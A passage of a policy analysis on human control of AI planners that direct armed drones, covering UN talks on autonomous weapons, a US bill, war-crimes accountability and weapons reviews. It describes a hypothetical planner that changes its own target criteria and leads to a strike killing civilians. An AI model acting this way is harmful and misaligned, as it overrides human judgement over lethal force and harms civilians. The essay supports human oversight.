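Diplomats have discussed the same problem for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons and whose member states decide by consensus. The treaty's group of governmental experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

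GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It listed ways for states to provide this:

- Keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
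- Make sure people can deactivate the weapons in time.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

The last measure would affect the planner most. If the planner counts as part of the system, it could move drones within the commander's limits, but it couldn't decide by itself that every covered truck on the eastern road is military. If it counts as outside the system, it could arguably change the drones' parameters any number of times. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep a clearer version, under which only a human could change the target and mission parameters.

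The experts changed the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in the report they adopted on 4 September 2026. The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. The adopted text covers weapons and components "operating together" that are capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, argues that the new wording could be much wider. For example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was clearly not part of the weapon under the old wording if the battery could fire without it. The new wording might include sensors and "deciders" in a network simply because they are capable of contributing to an attack.

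The group's chair maintained that the two versions mean the same thing. For the planner they probably do. The armed drones can't attack without its orders, so it is functionally integrated by any ordinary standard. The change matters more for the camera drones, or for an intelligence database that feeds the planner. Sari doesn't think the breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it could require states to conduct legal weapons reviews of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon.

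Delegates also changed the phrase about human judgement, settling on "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both nouns. A careless reader could take the new word order to allow software to do the controlling. A United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted this one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. On Turkey's reading, a commander who approved a plan at 05:30 and then watched might well meet the requirement.

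A week after the report was adopted, Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

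### What the November conference decided

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting "an international instrument". States will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but any one of the convention's 128 parties could block the mandate. The United States favoured voluntary norms.

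*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m., it still said states would negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the prohibitions, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concludes that states serious about the issue will have to work outside the CCW. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". That description is defensible if the result is compared with another round of open discussion, because the experts now have to produce a text. But this process can't produce a new binding rule on planners before the end of 2028, and Russia or the United States could block one then too.

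A treaty without the main military powers might still influence them, as some weapons bans have influenced states that never joined. But it would be less effective against a planner than against a landmine, because an inspector can recognise a landmine, while a planner that requires approval for each strike can be changed to run without it the next day.

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), has avoided the problem of definition by producing texts that cover military AI of every kind, including decision support. A planner therefore falls within them whether or not it is a weapon. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in Seoul calls for appropriate human involvement and rules out transferring responsibility to machines. But the REAIM texts are general and not binding, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration from the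 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

### A minimum set by Congress

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without a person's authorisation. As a statute, it would bind the Pentagon in a way that the department's own directive can't. By April, advocates were arguing that the law should require a minimum level of human involvement.

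The text of the directive alone makes a fairly strong case for setting a minimum in law. The Pentagon can rewrite its policy without a vote, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver board from the January 2026 AI strategy couldn't lift a requirement set by statute. If the bill covered the whole government, it would also apply to the CIA. A legal minimum would also give officers a specific rule to cite when a superior pressed them to turn approvals off.

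Opponents can point out that a minimum strict enough to matter would forbid some sensible uses. A person can't approve each interception when dozens of drones attack a barracks at once, so the law would need an exception for defence. Commanders would then have a reason to describe more of their attacks as defensive. Congress also amends laws slowly, and an enemy with no such rule could try to win by slowing down the approvals.

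Another objection is that a legal minimum may achieve little. A commander could meet a requirement for "authorisation" by pressing a key every two seconds, or by approving one broad plan at dawn. A statute for this design would have to specify what the person authorises. It could require a person to select each target vehicle outside a declared defensive zone, and to have access to the drones' original images as well as the planner's summary. The army would need more officers to meet that standard in a busy hour, but that seems acceptable for attacks near civilians.

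### Who answers for an unlawful strike

At 11:00, the planner at the bridge classifies a covered truck as military, partly because of a note it wrote at 07:00. The commander approves an attack, and a drone strikes the truck, killing the families inside. Several bodies of law apply, all written for human decision-makers.

The rule that fits best is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which, unlike the weapons rules, applies to planning directly. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off an attack when its target turns out to be civilian. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

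But the duty to verify a target falls on people. The *Rolling text* states the general principle that the law of war binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, which in effect excludes machines. When a staff officer plans an attack, he has his own duty to verify the target, in addition to the commander's. When software plans it, there is no staff officer with that duty, and the commander's duty has to cover both jobs. What was feasible for her depends on what the army gave her. If she could have opened the footage from another drone and didn't, she probably failed in her duty. If she had only one image and twenty seconds to check it, the failure lies more with whoever designed or approved that arrangement.

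Failing to take precautions isn't automatically a crime. Prosecutors generally have to show that an attacker meant to attack civilians, or on some views was reckless about it. An honest mistake by a commander who relied on a planner with good test results would rarely meet that standard.

Command responsibility is the usual way to hold superiors liable for crimes they didn't order. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are liable if forces under their effective control commit crimes, the commanders knew or should have known about them, and they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have the offenders punished. Each element depends on there being a human subordinate. The law doesn't recognise software as having criminal intent, so an AI planner can't commit a war crime for its commander to prevent, and the commander can't send it for trial.

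If a human captain deliberately attacked the families, and the commander had ignored the captain's attack on others two hours earlier, she could go to prison. If the planner carried out both attacks, the doctrine of command responsibility wouldn't apply to her, even though she had the same control and warning. Prosecutors would have to charge her with her own conduct, arguing that after the first attack she knew what the planner did with covered trucks and sent it out again. That argument gets stronger with each incident, but it is of little use for the first one.

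Some lawyers see this as a gap that needs new rules, a position that Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN experts, described in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The *Rolling text* says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would have states investigate incidents and ensure that individuals are accountable. This rules out blaming the computer, but it doesn't identify which individual is at fault when the commander, the tester and the developer each acted reasonably.

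Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces, so a claim for reparation doesn't depend on finding a guilty officer. Few states pay, however, unless they choose to or lose the war. State responsibility establishes who owes compensation, but it gives the people who bought, tested and used the planner less reason to be careful than personal liability would.

### Reviewing a planner that changes every month

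Weapons reviews are supposed to catch such problems earlier. Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon's directive also requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons, including when the services modify them. These reviews work well for a missile whose design stays fixed for years, but less well for a planner that gets each new commercial model within a month of its release.

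The directive requires a new senior review when changes to a system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures are substantial and take the system outside the scope of its approval. Replacing the planner's language model changes every parameter in the planner, but not its mission or intended targets. An official who wanted to avoid repeated reviews could define the first approval broadly enough to cover later models, for example by including any commercial model that passes a certain test.

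That might be acceptable if the test were good. Ruling out a misreading rate of one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trial missions. If a person needs five minutes to judge each one, the job takes 250 hours, so two full-time reviewers could assess one new model a month. An army can easily afford that, and speed alone is a poor reason to skip it, but choosing the right missions is much harder than judging them.

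The directive also requires tests after a system is modified, to confirm that the changes haven't degraded "critical safety features". A no-attack zone enforced on the drones themselves would pass this test whichever planner was used. But a new planner that gave less weight to refugees would also pass if nobody had listed that weighting as a safety feature.

The *Rolling text* has a better trigger for legal review because it depends on what a change does. States should review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. A new model would need review under that standard, and a new standing instruction might too. Read literally, the standard would even require review of the planner's 07:00 note about covered trucks, but lawyers can't review notes every few minutes. Under a workable rule, lawyers would review the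 model and the kinds of note it may write, and the commander would approve any note that changes what counts as a target.

### Where AI companies stop

AI companies have drawn their own lines in the Pentagon's orchestrator challenge. According to press reports, OpenAI's part is limited to turning commanders' speech into digital instructions. Anthropic submitted a bid that excluded autonomous targeting, and the Pentagon didn't select it. SpaceX and the AI developer xAI are reportedly working on the entire project.

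These limits could do some good, because a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than a buyer does and a narrow job is easier to test. But a company's limit covers only its own product. If one supplier limits its product to translation, another can supply the part that picks targets. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" also makes it hard for a supplier to keep a restriction that the law doesn't already impose. Many people would say that elected governments should settle such questions instead of companies, though so far governments have left much of this one open.

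Anthropic's line is hard to apply to a planner because even a model that only coordinates drones decides which roads the cameras watch, and a truck on an unwatched road never becomes a target. If the model also supplies the values in the assignment formula, it has done most of the targeting before anyone proposes an attack. The line would be clearer if the model could task only unarmed drones and a person issued attack orders through a separate channel.

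Translating an order can involve deciding what to attack, although it seems clerical, which makes OpenAI's line look firmer. The Pentagon's sample order is about a threat that crosses a named line, and drones can't act on the word "threat". If the digital format has a free-text field, the translator can copy the word, which takes almost no judgement about war, and leave the next program to interpret it. If the format requires a list of vehicle types, the translator has to decide whether a threat means tanks, any army truck, or a crowd on foot.

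The more exact a translator's output has to be, the more the translator decides, and simple drones need very exact orders. A person or a program must therefore settle what the commander meant before her order reaches the drone. OpenAI could keep to its limit if another company's software did this. It could also cross the limit without changing its model, if an engineer added a few required fields to the form the model fills in.

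The two jobs can be partly separated. When the order doesn't settle what goes in a field, the translator could leave it blank and prompt the commander to fill it in. She has time at 05:30 to say which vehicles count as threats, but she may not at 09:40, with refugees on the road and a failing radio link, so the software would need a safe default for each blank.

The army could find out in advance which fields need her by giving several experienced officers the same 200 orders and having each fill in the form independently. If the officers nearly always agree on a field and the model agrees with them, the model is translating the order when it fills in that field. If the officers differ, any answer is a decision about whom to attack, and a company whose model supplies one is doing more than turning speech into instructions.
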